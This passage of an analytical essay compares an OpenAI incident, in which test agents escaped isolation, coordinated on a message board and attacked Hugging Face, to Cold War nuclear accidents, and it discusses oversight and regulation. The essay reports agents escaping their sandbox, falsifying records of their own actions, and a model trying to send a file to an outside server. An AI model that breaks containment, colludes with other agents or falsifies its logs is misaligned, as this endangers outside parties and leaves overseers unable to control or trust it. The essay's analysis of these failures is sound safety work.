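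However, poor communication does not explain the decision of 27 June, because the staff who responded that day had connected the alert to the tests and to the message board and still advised against stopping. They may have thought the agents were still contained. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

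OpenAI ran these tests as a precaution, to find out how dangerous its models were and which safeguards they needed. The tests led to the accident, just as SAC's precaution of keeping a bomber over Thule led to the accident there.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But these events were not independent, because agents with impossible tasks kept working, looked for help and found one another. About 22% of the tasks (198 of 898) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anyone who multiplied the chances of the three events would underestimate the risk, as American officials did when they counted four separate safeguards in a bomb.

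California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he calls it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Bonta and OpenAI may both be right. The quick return to testing on 7 July is consistent with commercial pressure, but no published document shows that fear of a rival led to it.

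### Safeguards that shared a weakness

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but both barriers depended partly on one internal service that supplied the agents with software. By misusing that service, agents gained a message board and access to the internet. This was a common-cause failure, much like the break-up of the aircraft at Goldsboro.

OpenAI concluded that it needed several overlapping, independent controls. It also took the more basic step of removing the service from that research environment. Nancy Leveson prefers this kind of remedy, and keeping the cores separate protected early American bombs in the same way. The drawback is also similar, because agents that cannot obtain software or reach the internet are less useful.

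OpenAI also had systems that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but engineers made the estimate after they knew what to look for.

Competing companies can share weaknesses too. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organizations during misconfigured tests, and cases at Meta and Google reportedly involved the same testing company, Irregular. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and a British government institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Separate incidents can still share a cause, because a contractor's mistake in its standard setup may leave the same gap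 in the defences of every developer it works for.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation is the closest AI counterpart to the Drell panel, but it was much less independent. Three people worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits it valued at about $400,000.

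The investigators acknowledged these limits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report says so. The Drell panel had less reason to worry about future access, because it reported to Congress.

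One of their findings has no nuclear equivalent. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. At Malmstrom in 1962, it was a person who altered the evidence, whereas investigators of AI incidents may have to consider whether the system under investigation did so.

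According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry would examine whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. A reader who commented online on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted such inquiries to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require them after serious incidents.

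OpenAI took a partial step toward outside scrutiny in November. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that the company is letting METR and three other research groups examine unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems in a pilot programme. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models sabotage their safeguards. It can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may still withhold material.

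### Who can make a developer stop

After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It called the cost and the research delay significant. In the simplest race model, a team that slows down alone only improves its rivals' chances. OpenAI's decision fits the later version of the model better, because the public had found out about the failure. But OpenAI decides for itself when to resume. When it published its report in late August, the large run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

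On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately asked for stricter rules on advanced AI and pointed to their own pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). They may well be sincere, but such rules would also help them compete by slowing their rivals. The pressure to grow has not eased. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion from investors in November. The day before, their organization, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement criticizing the company's risk-taking.

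The arrangements now in place differ mostly in who sets their limits.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | If the developer does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI | Training continues |
| METR and Redwood's investigation | OpenAI, in agreement with the investigators | No investigation |
| OpenAI's pilot programme | OpenAI, in agreement with the researchers | Researchers lose access |
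| White House accord | The government and the companies | No legal penalty |
| California's lawsuit | A court | Court orders and fines, if the state wins |

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers, and Illinois has adopted an audit law. State officials can also demand information from unwilling companies. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August.

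California's case shows why this power may matter. In its account of the August reforms, OpenAI said that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges that on 20 September, during a training run, an agent again left its isolated environment. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI may not have classed the alert as severe. If the claim is true, the new rule fell short, as did the one that Harold Brown said had "eliminated" NORAD's testing problem.

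Congress has begun to use its auditors again. The GAO, which examined NORAD's computers in the 1980s, tested four widely used chatbots in the spring of 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators got usable information for planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the companies. Its tests covered misuse by people, not agents that escape control, but developers could not choose what the GAO examined.

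The United States has also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Like the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, it depends on the sender knowing what has happened. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to recognize that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to tell China during that time.

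### Nobody agrees on what to count

The Pentagon's count of nuclear accidents depended heavily on how it defined an accident, and AI developers have no agreed definition. California's complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. The higher number does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Without a definition of "incident", nobody can tell how many of these resemble the Hugging Face attack and how many the dummy bomb on the tennis court. A company that looks harder will also find more incidents, so a ranking by number of incidents would count against the developers with the best monitoring.

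### What outsiders know about Chinese developers

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, but the test environment blocked it. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that such behaviour happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million actions a week could still produce up to 100 attempts in that time.

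Cohere sells competing models, so it had an interest in the result. Outside researchers thought the model had probably learned the behaviour in training, where it may often have saved files on Alibaba's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, critics also said Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Cohere then published the raw records of its tests.

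Outsiders could examine this model because Alibaba lets anyone download and run it. In this respect Chinese developers that publish their models are more open than American ones that do not. But outsiders can learn little from a published model about what happened during its training or internal testing, where OpenAI's problems began.

The absence of a Chinese report like OpenAI's is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that half of all developers have had a serious incident. If those developers disclose it 80% of the time, a developer that has disclosed nothing still has about a 17% chance of having had an incident. If they disclose it only 10% of the time, the chance is about 47%, close to the original 50%, so outsiders learn almost nothing from silence. Outsiders don't know the disclosure rate in China. The American rate is uncertain too, since OpenAI disclosed its role in July only after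 Hugging Face had announced the attack.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Some differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Anyone who obtains a model's file can copy it, which is not possible with a warhead. Two countries dominated the Cold War arms race, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. AI also changes faster. SAC flew the same type of bomber for decades, so engineers had time to learn its faults. OpenAI's isolated test environment had passed earlier checks, but the company's newer models found previously unknown weaknesses.

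Other differences favour AI developers. The always/never problem is milder for them, because a laboratory that stops work for two weeks loses time and money but does not expose its country to a surprise attack. Most incidents so far have done limited damage, so engineers can learn from many real failures, whereas nuclear engineers had few accidents to study and could not repeat them. OpenAI could run its monitors on the records of the actual attack to see what they would have caught. It later built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding systems, and found that its normal product safeguards could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold.

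A court can fine a private company or order it to change its practices, which would have been almost unthinkable for SAC. But a company may withhold information to protect trade secrets as well as to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning METR could quote.

There is also a good case for rejecting the nuclear comparison altogether. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, and governments have tried to keep it in as few hands as possible. AI models write software, answer questions and do many other ordinary jobs, so treating them like warheads would give up large benefits and concentrate power in a few companies or ministries. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta support models that anyone can download. Ivan Zhang, a founder of Cohere, wants companies to treat such models like any other program downloaded from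 the internet.

This is a strong objection to copying nuclear policies, such as strict custody, for every AI model, but a weaker objection to comparing the organizations. Ignored warnings and safeguards with a shared weakness also occur in chemical plants and spacecraft, and the Hugging Face attack involved both.

### Whether democracies will do better

Those who expect democracies to manage AI risk better can point to the months after July 2026. A company hit by the attack announced it, journalists examined OpenAI's explanation, states demanded documents, and someone filed a complaint in court. A congressional agency published tests of the main products. A developer in a one-party state would be much less likely to face all of this.

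The case against this optimism is that most of the pressure came after the attack. The public did not know about the warnings in May and June, so it could not react to them. Outsiders cannot see inside a company's test environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that the extent of OpenAI's violations is still unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency".

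An authoritarian government might be able to stop a dangerous project faster, because it would not have to win a lawsuit first. But it would have to hear about the danger, and managers who expect punishment have good reason not to report it.

National rivalry could also weaken the democratic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly, and that it hinders American and Chinese cooperation on safety research. If the American government came to see the country's AI laboratories mainly as weapons in a contest with China, it could classify their failures, and the public might learn as little about them as it did about Hanford.
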